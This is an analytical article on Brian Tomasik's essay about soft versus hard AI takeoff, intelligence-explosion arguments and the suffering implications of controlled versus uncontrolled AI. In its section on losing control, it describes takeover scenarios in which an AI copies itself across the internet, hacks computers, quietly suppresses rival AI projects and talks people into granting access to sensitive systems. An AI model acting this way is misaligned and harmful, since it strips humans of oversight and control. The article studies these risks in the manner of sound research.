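# Brian Tomasik's essay "Thoughts on Robots, AI, and Intelligence Explosion": soft and hard takeoff

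## The essay and what it means by soft and hard takeoff

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* is a long essay by Brian Tomasik on how advanced artificial intelligence is likely to arrive and what that means for people whose main moral aim is to prevent suffering. Tomasik first wrote it in May 2014 and kept revising it until January 2019. He thinks AI will probably change the world through many incremental advances spread across society, which he calls a soft takeoff. The alternative is a hard takeoff, in which one project's system suddenly outstrips everyone else's. He thought a hard takeoff was possible and that a soft takeoff could also be dangerous.

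By his own account, Tomasik graduated in computer science from Swarthmore College in 2009, spent four years at Microsoft improving Bing's search results, and in 2013 helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long-run future. The institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, according to *Brian Tomasik*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Tomasik was writing about whether software might suffer well before the essay. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes him as saying he coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" on a utilitarian forum in 2011. He meant processes inside a larger computer system that might themselves suffer.

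Tomasik's values explain why he wanted a separate analysis. In *History of This Website*, a page on his site Essays on Reducing Suffering, he describes himself before 2006 as an ordinary utilitarian who thought that creating new happiness was a moral priority. That year, after reading the philosopher David Pearce and talking to a friend, he came to believe that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of experiences like torture. In an undated table of beliefs on the same site, he assigns 90% of the altruistic part of his values to negative utilitarianism (the view that morality is about reducing suffering) with a focus on extreme suffering. The other 10% goes to a mixture that includes happiness, love, knowledge and paperclips, the last a reference to a famous thought experiment. He therefore has to ask how much suffering the surviving world would contain, as well as whether humanity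 survives AI.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the essay bears the dates 14 May 2014 and 3 January 2019. Its web address reflects an older title, "Thoughts on Robots, AI, and Intelligence Explosion", though it is unclear when Tomasik dropped that title. He expanded the essay between the two dates. Much of the opening was written before the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* later in 2014. Tomasik then added a long reply to Bostrom and, later still, a discussion of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Some passages may therefore not reflect what he thought in 2014.

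### The change of mind

Tomasik favored a soft takeoff only after a long time leaning toward the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a later forum essay, quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 reasoning. He argued that once an AI can rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, each improvement helps it find the next. Either the improvements soon run out, or they compound and the AI improves explosively, which he called going "foom". Steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow range he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

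Tomasik admits that he had held this view partly out of respect for Yudkowsky, without thinking through the details. In early 2014 a friend objected that computing power severely limits human-level minds. If one such mind needs a great deal of hardware, a small team with a clever program cannot turn it into a thousand minds overnight. The friend expected AI advances to come slowly and spread through society. Tomasik read more and came to agree. He thought that science moves gradually, and that even in human evolution no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents.

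The friend, however, concludes both that progress will be slower and that it will spread. Scarce hardware is a decent reason to expect the first but a weaker reason to expect the second, because scarcity also favours whoever owns the most hardware.

Tomasik's definitions cover both how fast AI advances and how concentrated the advance is. In a hard takeoff, a single computer or set of computers "rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own", meaning far more capable than people. In a soft takeoff, AI transforms society as a whole "in a more distributed, continuous fashion". In his table of beliefs, he gives a soft takeoff a 70% probability. He warns there that most of his numbers are quick guesses about somewhat vague propositions, so the 70% means little more than "probably". The remaining 30% need not all go to a hard takeoff, because a takeoff could fit neither definition.

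### Five questions inside one distinction

The definitions mix several things. "Rapidly" is about speed, "continuous" is about the shape of progress, and "single" and "distributed" are about how many actors matter. Tomasik saw some of this himself. He called the distinction a matter of degree and doubted that the length of the process was the most relevant way to divide up the scenarios. At least five questions are worth keeping apart:

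1. **When does human-level AI arrive?** This means AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can do. Tomasik's median guess was about 90 years away.
2. **How fast does it then pass humans?** He expected the step from human-level AI to AI significantly smarter than all of humanity combined to take years at least, if not decades.
3. **Is progress continuous?** He thought so, since almost all past AI innovations had moved in tiny steps.
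4. **Does one project lead?** He considered it possible that one country would, but thought distributed development perhaps more likely.
5. **Do humans stay in control?** A soft takeoff gave him no assurance of it.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Human-level AI could arrive in a century and pass us within a month, or arrive soon and then improve over decades. The easiest mistake is to assume that "continuous" means "slow", and the best corrective is the work of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Tomasik quotes with approval.

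In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one with a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, which is closer to what the world is used to, doubling takes about 23 years. If output doubled over four years, again over the next two, and again in the year after that, the economy would grow eightfold in seven years. This would still count as a slow takeoff, though few people living through it would call it slow.

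Christiano expects AI that produces, say, 50% growth to come before AI powerful enough to produce 100% growth, probably years before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds that a takeoff can count as continuous even without a gap of years. Progress would be discontinuous if it switched to a new mode of growth, visible as a sudden jump in AI's capability or in the rate at which capability improves.

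On the continuous path, systems somewhat below human level already speed up AI research. If the underlying problem is equally hard in both cases, this path therefore reaches human level *sooner* than one on which nothing accelerates until a threshold. People get more warning, in that they see strange things happening beforehand, but they may get fewer years. Tomasik expected a takeoff that was both soft and far off, and he could be right about one and wrong about the other.

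Tomasik endorses Christiano's claim that "rapid, discontinuous, and unanticipated developments" are unlikely. Someone can accept that claim and still expect rapid developments that are continuous and widely anticipated.

### Who steers the outcome

For practical purposes, Tomasik preferred to ask who would control AI's development. If control lies mainly with the few developers of a "seed AI", an early system built to improve itself, altruists should concentrate on influencing a small circle of AI experts, or the military and corporate leaders above them. If society as a whole shapes how people build and use AI, then governance, social dynamics and thinkers with no technical background matter too. They affect how much AI research happens and how people use and adjust each generation of the technology as it matures.

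This question is better than "how many months?" because its answer changes what someone should do in the near term. But counting the actors does not fully answer it. A thousand firms may each have a say in how AI develops while competition keeps any of them from stopping, and their society would then take part in the outcome without really steering it. Tomasik's account of how a soft takeoff might go wrong looks much like this.

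### Soft, and still out of human hands

Tomasik calls an AI "controlled" if some group of humans successfully controls it, and he deliberately includes evil humans. He calls an AI that no humans direct "uncontrolled" or "rogue." He avoids "friendly AI" because it leaves unclear whose interests the AI is friendly to, and he finds that even "aligned AI" hints at a morally correct target. He thought slow takeoffs were generally more likely to leave AI controlled, but he saw exceptions, since a very careful group might control a fast-moving system better than committees and messy politics would control a slow one.

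Tomasik writes that many uncontrolled intelligence explosions would probably happen "softly though inexorably". His model for this is the world economy, which he compares to a paperclip maximizer, the AI in a thought experiment whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, regardless of the harm to everything else. The economy is more capable than any single person, and it improves itself because better tools and knowledge help people make still better ones. It moves in directions that no individual chose, and it roughly maximizes output. Tomasik then imagines machines joining the economy. They become useful trading partners, then put humans out of business by being more productive, then gain political influence, and soon control the world. This would not require a war. He cites the way one species displaces another, and also the browser contest between Internet Explorer and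 Netscape.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected in 2015 to classing human organisations as superintelligences, since no number of chimpanzees, however well organised, will learn to write. Tomasik answered that organisations evolve, because well-run companies last longer and others copy their methods. He conceded that the gains are far less dramatic than those neurons achieve by forming a brain. The comparison between an economy and a superintelligence seems weaker when it comes to goals. An economy produces what buyers will pay for, so human wants still shape the result as long as people do the buying, whereas nothing similar constrains a paperclip maximizer. But this objection holds only while humans have most of the purchasing power, and in the sequence Tomasik describes, they lose it.

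A second route to losing control is quicker and involves less of the economy. Tomasik thought that an AI of only human-level intelligence might take over human infrastructure, and hence the world, if it could distribute copies of itself over the internet. "No 'foom' is required", he wrote. The copies might spread as software that people want to install, then hack computers worldwide, quietly suppress rival AI projects, or talk people into giving them access to sensitive systems. He found such scenarios more plausible than a rapidly self-improving superintelligence. They fit neither of his definitions well, since one system ends up in charge without first becoming superintelligent.

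Tomasik expected power to concentrate in the long run whether the takeoff was soft or hard. Even in a soft takeoff, humans would at some point be unable to keep up with the pace of AI thinking and would have to hand over control to trusted AIs or to uploads, which are detailed simulations of human brains. Several comparable systems might then balance one another for a while. Eventually, he thought, a singleton was plausible. A singleton is a single agent or stable coalition that makes the highest-level decisions for the world. His first reason is that a human king can always face a revolt, whereas a computer can reprogram its servants to want to obey. His second is that competition is unstable, because sooner or later one faction wins or the factions strike a lasting bargain, and competition does not return. He added that the bargain could break down if the factions still had underlying disagreements.

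His table gives a 72% probability that Earth eventually comes under a singleton of some sort, and he gives a soft takeoff 70%. Read as plain probabilities, these figures must overlap by at least 42 percentage points (70 + 72 − 100), so he had to give at least a 42% chance to a soft takeoff followed by a singleton. The guesses are too rough to support much arithmetic, but they do show that he considered a soft takeoff compatible with one power being in charge at the end.

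### Two cases that strain the distinction

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945, but it did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. Tomasik uses this example to question the idea that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence would take over the world. The example is awkward for someone who believes technology develops gradually, because the bomb was a sudden jump. Tomasik concedes elsewhere in the essay that acquiring nuclear weapons may be the closest example of one discrete step that transforms a country's position. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats the bomb as a pure case of physics forcing a discontinuity, because a chain reaction does not occur until many breakthroughs come together.

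The American nuclear monopoly may offer little comfort, since it is only one case and it ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Tomasik points out that AI should allow far more sophisticated surveillance and control than was possible in the 1940s, so its owner might keep a monopoly without drastic measures. Or the leading country might outcompete everyone else economically, making military power unnecessary.

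A secret government project is also hard to classify as soft or hard. Tomasik allows that governments might take over AI research in the style of the Manhattan Project and keep the advances to themselves. He says the researchers inside would still add cognitive abilities in small steps. That may well be right, but the project would then meet only the "continuous" half of his definition of a soft takeoff, not the "distributed" half. Outsiders would see nothing for years and then encounter a finished system. The project therefore belongs with the hard takeoffs on the question he considered the practical one, which is who steers. He took the possibility of a government project seriously, and his table gives a 62% probability that a government will build the first human-level AGI, if humans build one at all.

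## Why Tomasik doubted a sudden intelligence explosion

The argument for a hard takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Bostrom developed the idea in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*. The argument that Tomasik attacks has four steps:

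1. People will eventually build machines that are as good as people at designing machines.
2. From then on, the rate of progress depends on how intelligent the machines are, and rises as they improve.
3. Progress therefore accelerates sharply, and machines go from human level to far beyond it in a short time.
4. The first project to get there leaves the rest of the world behind.

Tomasik largely accepts the first step. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he estimates a roughly 75% chance of human-level AI within 300 years if no great disaster intervenes. He doubts the third step and, more firmly, the fourth.

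Bostrom defined the rate at which intelligence grows as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance", or the effort going into improving a system divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. He expected effort to surge around human level and recalcitrance to stay flat or fall. He also described a "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, restated the chapter's argument as numbered premises in *Superintelligence 6* and did not think it held. The premise she found most controversial is that fast progress before the crossover either explodes by itself or brings the crossover close.

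Tomasik gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

### The equations

Tomasik writes I for the intelligence of AI systems and dI/dt for the rate at which it grows. While humans do the designing, dI/dt = c, where c is a constant level of engineering ability, and I rises in a straight line. Once AIs design themselves, dI/dt = kI, so smarter systems improve faster and I = Ae^(kt), where A is the starting level. (The essay prints the exponent without the k.)

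Tomasik argues that exponential growth can lag behind steady human progress for a long time, depending heavily on the constants. Suppose an AI's intelligence starts at 1 on some scale and human engineers add 10 units a year, so that after t years it is I = 1 + 10t. A self-improving AI that also starts at 1 and grows as e^(kt) would take about 65 years to catch up if k is 0.1 a year, but about 3.6 years if k is 1.

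This comparison slightly understates the case for an explosion, because human engineers would keep working after the machines started. If both contribute, dI/dt = 10 + kI, and growth is never slower than it would be with humans alone. With k at 0.1, the machines contribute as much as the humans once I reaches 100, which takes about seven years. With k at 1, they do so once I reaches 10, after about seven months.

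Tomasik also distrusts the formula. He sees no reason why progress should be exactly proportional to intelligence, since the problems may get harder along the way. The usual way to allow for this is to add an exponent, which gives dI/dt = kI^a. Each doubling of I then takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before. If a is below 1, doublings get slower. At a = 1/2, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If a is 1, they all take the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If a is above 1, they shorten so quickly that I reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if a is 2, k is 0.1 and I starts at 1, the first doubling takes five years, the second takes two and a half, and infinitely many fit into ten years.

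In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), written for the research organization Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord draws on recent economic models of AI research to explain what might set the exponent. In these models, the supply of AI labor is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. If computing power is held constant, the exponent on efficiency is 1 + λ − β. λ is at most 1 and falls when researchers get in each other's way, while β rises when ideas become harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. Two of Tomasik's objections, that problems get harder and that work is hard to divide, are claims about these two quantities. Both can be true while growth still accelerates. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.3.

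But Ord doubts that growth would approach infinity. Designing, training and testing a new system takes time, and the formula can only reach infinity if that time shrinks toward zero. In 2025 Eth and Davidson modeled AI systems that speed up their own training, but did not suppose that this could go on forever. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines take over the research, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off.

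The units are also a problem because, as Ord points out, the same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Tomasik's I has no agreed scale, so his equations are good for showing what follows from an assumption but poor for prediction.

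### Harder problems and slow parts

Tomasik asks why the point at which machines can modify themselves should be special. People already understand the source code of AI systems and are far more intelligent than those systems. It is usually easier to improve something less intelligent than yourself than something equally intelligent, so if anything, AI should already be undergoing an intelligence explosion. He compares AI to a company chasing the market leader, which can copy the leader's designs while the leader has to develop its own.

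AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, is a difficult case for this view. As Yudkowsky recounts in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), it started with no human games to learn from and passed the best human players in three days by playing against itself. It had no stronger player to copy. It did have the advantage of an exact result at the end of every game, which a designer of minds lacks. But the objection also doesn't account for the possibility that, as improvements become harder to find, far more designers will be looking for them and working far faster.

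Robin Hanson objects that problems get harder as the people working on them get smarter. Students learn how to learn, yet the economic value of further schooling eventually falls off. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the last century without accelerating. Computers made engineers much more capable, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did not speed up. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially despite every obstacle, because people find ways around whatever runs short. He also infers from the growth of hominid brains over the last few million years that extra brain tissue brought increasing returns.

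Hanson seems to have good evidence against an explosion that speeds up without limit, but it does not show that progress is slowing down. Even at a constant pace, Moore's law is exponential growth. But sustaining that pace took more and more effort, and nobody knows whether AI labor would grow fast enough to do more than maintain it.

François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library, argued in 2017 that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. Tomasik agreed and compared this to the agricultural rule that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth. For example, if AI did nine tenths of a research project instantly, the remaining tenth would still take as long as before, so the whole project would go only ten times as fast.

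Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of human-only progress into each year, even if the underlying curve kept its shape. Yudkowsky complains that arguments from such limits move from "bounded" to "harmless". Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly predicts that a shortage of training data would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt a takeoff that lasts days, but a weaker reason to doubt one that lasts a few years.

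Work also doesn't divide perfectly. Some tasks have to happen in order, and adding people to an engineering project brings diminishing returns. Tomasik expected some overhead even among computers, which can share work more smoothly. Yudkowsky's favorite illustration of this problem is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who were coordinating online, led by four chess masters. But Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from the game. If many minds combine badly, the world's researchers achieve less together than one would expect from their number, so a single unified system can outdo them more easily. Tomasik's objection is therefore much weaker against a project that relies on a single very fast mind than against one that relies on a million copies of an AI.

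### One project against the world economy

One of the more convincing objections, in Tomasik's view, came from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. Hall argued that to become a world superpower by improving itself, an AI would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their natural resources and machinery. It would do much better to specialize and sell its services, as ambitious people do. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) recalled that half a century of attempts to build an AI that improves itself indefinitely had failed, and that critics had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

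Yudkowsky answers that a single system can sometimes beat everything civilization has achieved on a problem, as the chess computer Deep Blue did in the 1990s. He adds that an AI able to design its own proteins might build whatever machinery it needs and stop depending on the human economy. Tomasik thought AIs would rely on people for a long time for electricity, cooling, buildings and security guards.

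Chess is a poor guide here because AI research, unlike a running chess program, needs outside inputs such as chips, data and experiments. But Hall's objection, like the earlier one about scarce hardware, applies much less to a company or government that already owns a large share of the world's computers.

### Bostrom's reasons for a fast takeoff

Tomasik summarized Bostrom's chapter as six arguments and answered them as a self-described devil's advocate, acknowledging that Bostrom might be right. Søren Elverlin, who hosts an online reading group on AI safety, responded to Tomasik's answers in a video presentation. Tomasik added a note to the essay saying he agreed with some of Elverlin's points and disagreed with others.

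Bostrom's first argument is that AI may lack one key insight whose discovery would bring dramatic progress. Tomasik could think of few precedents. Neural networks arrived in stages, and even the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning might only halve a system's error rate, a valuable gain but far smaller than a hard takeoff needs. Hanson said that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of overall architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives the general reason that large systems with many interacting parts tend to improve smoothly. Bostrom also suggested that an AI's progress might go unnoticed until it crossed a threshold, but Tomasik called this absurd because developers measure performance constantly.

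Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had supplied the missing precedent, in which one big insight let a single team skip the detailed work of all its competitors. One DeepMind program learned to play dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen, without separate experts for each game. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, overtook the commercial Go programs without borrowing their many small refinements.

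Tomasik accepted that a new general tool can make specialized tools obsolete all at once. But few people had tried hard to win at most Atari games before DeepMind did. DeepMind's 2015 player scored below human level at Ms. Pac-Man, and Microsoft researchers beat the game in 2017 by working only on that game. The same DeepMind player scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge until researchers added a form of curiosity. He thought one system could manage Go without help because the game has simple rules and a small, fully visible board. A program facing real-world problems would need services such as Google search, which no simple AI on a few machines could reproduce.

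This answer seems fair about Go, but it implies that insight can beat accumulated detail in some domains. The disagreement is then about how much of AI research resembles Go, which can't be determined from a list of games.

The second argument is that an AI might cross a threshold, become able to read, and then absorb the whole internet. Tomasik replies that humanity has already read most of the internet, since people wrote it, and has not become superintelligent in the relevant sense. His better reply is that an AI that reads like a ten-year-old would have had a predecessor that read like a six-year-old, and before that a cruder one that used simplified text. Each would already have read what it could, because companies deploy a product as soon as modest gains make it worth selling. Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* raised the same doubt. One of them suggested that reading might fail completely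 until the right algorithm is found, then noticed that this again relies on the missing insight, which would itself need explaining.

Bostrom also expected funding and the number of researchers to rise sharply once a system demonstrated human-level ability. Tomasik thought funding might increase 10 times, or perhaps 50 times in an arms race like the Cold War. Fifty times the hardware would mean fifty human-level AIs instead of one, which he did not think was obviously important. He expected the increase to start before AI reached human level, since companies and militaries would not ignore a system that was close to it. New researchers would need years of training, and the number of people working on safety might grow in proportion.

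Tomasik is less dismissive of funding elsewhere in the essay, where he suspects that 10 to 50 times more of it could make AI research at least ten times faster, an effect that is hard to treat as unimportant. His point about timing supports his doubt better, because money that arrives before AI reaches human level cannot also cause a jump at that level. Grace looked at renewable energy, where public spending rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little connection between spending and technical progress.

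The fifth argument is that the AI would eventually contribute more to its own improvement than its human engineers do. Tomasik answers that economies and Moore's law also build on their own growth without exploding. The sixth is that a focused project could advance faster than a larger world that is busy with other things. Tomasik replies that 15 people took about four years to build Watson, the IBM system that played *Jeopardy!*, using tools that millions of others had developed. A general intelligence able to take over the world would be a far bigger advance, and he thought that much of the dispute between soft and hard takeoff was about how many people it would require.

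### Small differences between brains

Tomasik considered Yudkowsky's claim that a "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together in the space of possible brain designs to be among the strongest arguments for a hard takeoff. If they are, an AI that climbed slowly toward human level might pass through the whole human range quickly. Yudkowsky argues from genetics that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal, so geniuses differ from other people only in details. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for evolution to build on. Scott Alexander made the related point that evolution took some twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, while getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands.

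Tomasik replied that evolution was mostly selecting for things other than intelligence during those twenty million years. Hominid brains also reached about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains before language or farming appeared, so he credited most of the later gains to culture, which accumulates slowly. He conceded the main point, that small changes to a brain can produce enormous differences in what it does when there is plenty to learn from. He kept his estimate of years or decades because he thought the necessary improvements were immense and hardware would limit them. If hardware became many orders of magnitude more efficient, progress could be faster.

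Tomasik also argues that nobody works alone. One Einstein with a million village idiots to help him would get further than one Einstein with pencil and paper, and software already provides this kind of help. If human intelligence is 1 and the intelligence of an AI able to build smarter AI is 2, our tools take us to 1.1, then 1.2, then 1.3, with no sudden jump.

Even if tools improve smoothly, results may not. If software does half of a job instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the job goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Automating the last few percent speeds up the work most, so reaching full human ability could still bring a sharp acceleration after decades of small steps.

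### Speed and copying

Tomasik conceded that the speed of digital minds and the ability to copy them were "perhaps the strongest arguments" for a takeoff that looks rapid to humans. He reckoned that a human-level AI thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person would be worth 10,000 engineers, if its output rose in proportion to its speed. It would experience about 27 years of subjective time each calendar day. He expected the world to have more than 10,000 AI developers by then, but with enough hardware, the AI could be copied until its total thinking time far exceeded theirs.

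Experiments and computing time would limit the gain from faster thinking. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers thinking a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold. Hanson argued that faster minds would bring a single jump in output without permanently raising the growth rate. Tomasik granted that even one jump could radically change the balance of power between humans and machines.

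Tomasik could accept something like an intelligence explosion in calendar time and still reject a hard takeoff, because he did not think the explosion would give one project control of the world. Any wealthy and technically advanced group close to the frontier could buy fast hardware and copy its own AIs, so all such groups would gain the same advantage. Slightly less capable AIs would already be in wide use and could respond at machine speed on behalf of humans. His example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading made share prices fall rapidly and an automatic circuit breaker stopped the fall.

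The weak point in Tomasik's argument is the phrase "close to the frontier". Suppose two projects grow exponentially at the same rate k, and one is six months behind. If k is 1 a year, the leader is about 1.65 times as capable as its rival. If k is 10, it is about 148 times as capable. Ord likewise warns that faster progress widens the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. At either rate, the follower reaches each level six months after the leader, so Tomasik's conclusion depends on how much the leader can do in that time.

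## What the essay implies for people who want to reduce suffering

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik asked whether AI that humans control would cause more or less suffering than AI that nobody controls. Unlike most people who worry about a project racing ahead and taking over the world, he did not assume that losing control of AI would be the worst outcome. He thought suffering reducers should work out the answer before pushing hard in either direction.

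Tomasik thought the argument that uncontrolled AI would reduce suffering left out everything the AI would build after killing all life on Earth. According to that argument, the AI would also mine other planets for resources, and so end both suffering and happiness wherever it went. Uncontrolled AI might therefore seem the lesser evil if only suffering counts.

### Why extinction would not end suffering

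Almost any goal gives an advanced AI a reason to colonize space, if only to build supercomputers and learn more. Tomasik thought this applied even to an AI that cared only about pressing its own reward button, because it might want to guard against aliens and find out whether physics allows more button-pressing before the stars burn out. He saw an exception in an AI with a modest goal and a preference for simple plans. Such an AI might kill everyone and then stay on Earth.

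An AI spreading through space would try to understand ecosystems, brains and alien civilizations. Tomasik cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some complex systems will do is to run them step by step. The AI might therefore run huge numbers of detailed simulations, with nothing to dull the pain of the creatures inside. Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate that planet down to its basic physics. The AI would have to simplify, and he expects it to save the detail for important structures such as the cells of living organisms, which are also the parts most likely to suffer.

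The AI's workers might suffer too. Robots that move through dangerous surroundings may need something like fear or stress, and a robot with its pain switched off for battle might still be distressed at failing its task. But Tomasik thought much of a paperclip maximizer's work would be dull and mechanical. Once the factories were running, simple machines could do nearly everything under a few intelligent supervisors.

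### The estimates

Tomasik assigned numbers to all this, in arbitrary units, and said they were made up. Negative numbers represent suffering and positive numbers represent suffering prevented. He uses "human-inspired AI" here to mean AI that pursues human values.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
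| Behavior that humans would find crazy or extreme | −10 | |
| Preserving wild-animal suffering | | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature | | −3 |
| Simulations that humans value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to make the universe bigger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

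Human empathy makes experiments less cruel in the second column. But human values are more complicated than a goal of making paperclips and need constant computing, so Tomasik expected more subroutines. He gave valued simulations −100 because he thought people might run an enormous number of them and some would contain horrors, such as video games with conscious monsters to kill. Others might contain suffering that nobody notices, like insects caught by spiders on the ceiling at a simulated party. The score does not imply that he thought most of the simulations would be painful.

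The totals favor the uncontrolled AI by 18.2 units, but later in the essay Tomasik writes that a first-guess calculation may favor human-inspired AI. These statements are inconsistent, and he may have revised one without the other. A small change would reverse the order, such as reducing the −100 for valued simulations by a fifth.

The totals are also close only because of the two most speculative rows, which cover unforeseen possibilities. Without them, uncontrolled AI scores −110 and human-inspired AI scores −208.2, nearly twice as bad.

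Another large uncertainty is whether the uncontrolled AI is a maximizer or a minimizer. An AI built to eliminate cancer would prefer a smaller universe, with fewer places for cancer to occur. For such an AI, Tomasik changes the −100 for expanding the universe to about +50, because he supposes that expanding it is twice as easy as shrinking it. The total then rises from −210 to −60. He guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers but does not know by how much. If one uncontrolled AI in five were a minimizer, the average would be −180.

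In his table of beliefs, Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would, in expectation, result in less suffering than uncontrolled AI. *My beliefs*, by his friend Pablo Stafforini, reproduces an earlier version of the table with a figure of 65%, but that was the probability that Tomasik would believe this if he thought about the problem for another ten years. Someone who expects that more thought would probably lead them to favor control slightly, but might lead them to oppose it strongly, could be nearly undecided now. The drop from 65% to 52% is therefore poor evidence that Tomasik changed his mind.

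Stafforini's own answer was 5%. He thought uncontrolled AI would most likely involve no suffering, and that human-controlled AI would involve some suffering but much more happiness. He traces the disagreement to the nature of suffering. As he describes Tomasik's view, something counts as suffering roughly to the degree that we decide to care about it, so an AI's internal processes can qualify fairly easily. If Stafforini is right, the values in the first column shrink toward zero. He still would not have to welcome uncontrolled AI, because he gives happiness the same weight as suffering of equal intensity.

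### Near misses and designs that fail safely

Tomasik also worried about an AI whose goals are almost right. Suppose its designers want it to create vast numbers of happy simulated people, and it skimps on detail to save computing power. The simulated people might have mental disorders, or go mad in surroundings unsuited to human minds. An AI with a random goal, such as making paperclips, would almost never create such people because its goal has nothing to do with people. An AI under human control would probably do it less, because someone should notice and fix the problem. The danger may therefore be greatest if safety research brings an AI's goals close to human values but doesn't keep humans in charge.

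Funding AI safety to reduce suffering could backfire. Progress from random goals to nearly right ones could increase suffering, though further progress could reduce it. Whether an extra researcher helps depends on how far the field gets in time, which nobody knows.

Tomasik responded by looking for designs that do less harm if control fails. He would much rather lose control of a minimizer than of a maximizer. Simple goals might also need fewer suffering subroutines than complicated ones, and goals that use up resources might be safer than goals that are easy to satisfy. An AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible uses its resources on paperclips, whereas an AI that aims to make at least one on every planet soon finishes and can use the rest for research to check that it has really succeeded. But the first AI might try to create new universes while the second might not, and the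 second would be easier to bargain with, so it is hard to say which goal is safer.

Tomasik saw a problem with the most obvious safeguard, a built-in ban on colonizing space. Anyone who could make such a ban work could probably have controlled the AI in the first place. This objection is weaker against the other ideas, since designers have to choose some goal anyway and could choose one that fails less badly. But they may be hard to persuade. Tomasik guessed that most AI scientists would want an AI that killed humanity to at least spread life and complexity through space, which is close to the opposite of what he wanted.

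### Takeoff speed and the case for betting on a hard takeoff

Tomasik thought one clear advantage of a fast takeoff was that it makes a singleton more likely and so might prevent a disastrous conflict among AIs. A slow takeoff gives more people time to take part, strike compromises and find less damaging paths. Humans are also more likely to keep control in a slow takeoff, but his 52% estimate makes this a weak consideration either way. The main tradeoff is therefore between less conflict and more time to negotiate, and he did not quantify either.

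He was similarly torn about public attention. More people thinking about AI would notice more ways it could fail, and public pressure might restrain an arms race, as it did with nuclear weapons. But attention could also speed up an arms race, or lead a frightened public to demand measures that backfire.

Someone who thinks a soft takeoff is likely may still have reason to prepare for a hard one. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued this in a post for the Global Priorities Project, which defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts months, weeks or days. In a slow takeoff, they argued, the danger would become obvious, and society might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as it had done before. Researchers would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with. In a fast takeoff, the world would have to rely mostly on what a few people had done in advance, so each extra piece of early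 work would matter more.

If a hard takeoff has a 10% probability and a soft one 90%, work aimed at the hard case is better when it does more than nine times as much good there as work aimed at the soft case does in a soft takeoff, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the amount already done, a hundredfold difference in total effort is easily enough to meet that threshold. If the probability of a hard takeoff is only 1%, the threshold rises to 99, and the argument becomes much less secure. The argument also assumes that early work can succeed in a hard takeoff, since neglect isn't a reason to work on a problem that can't be solved in time.

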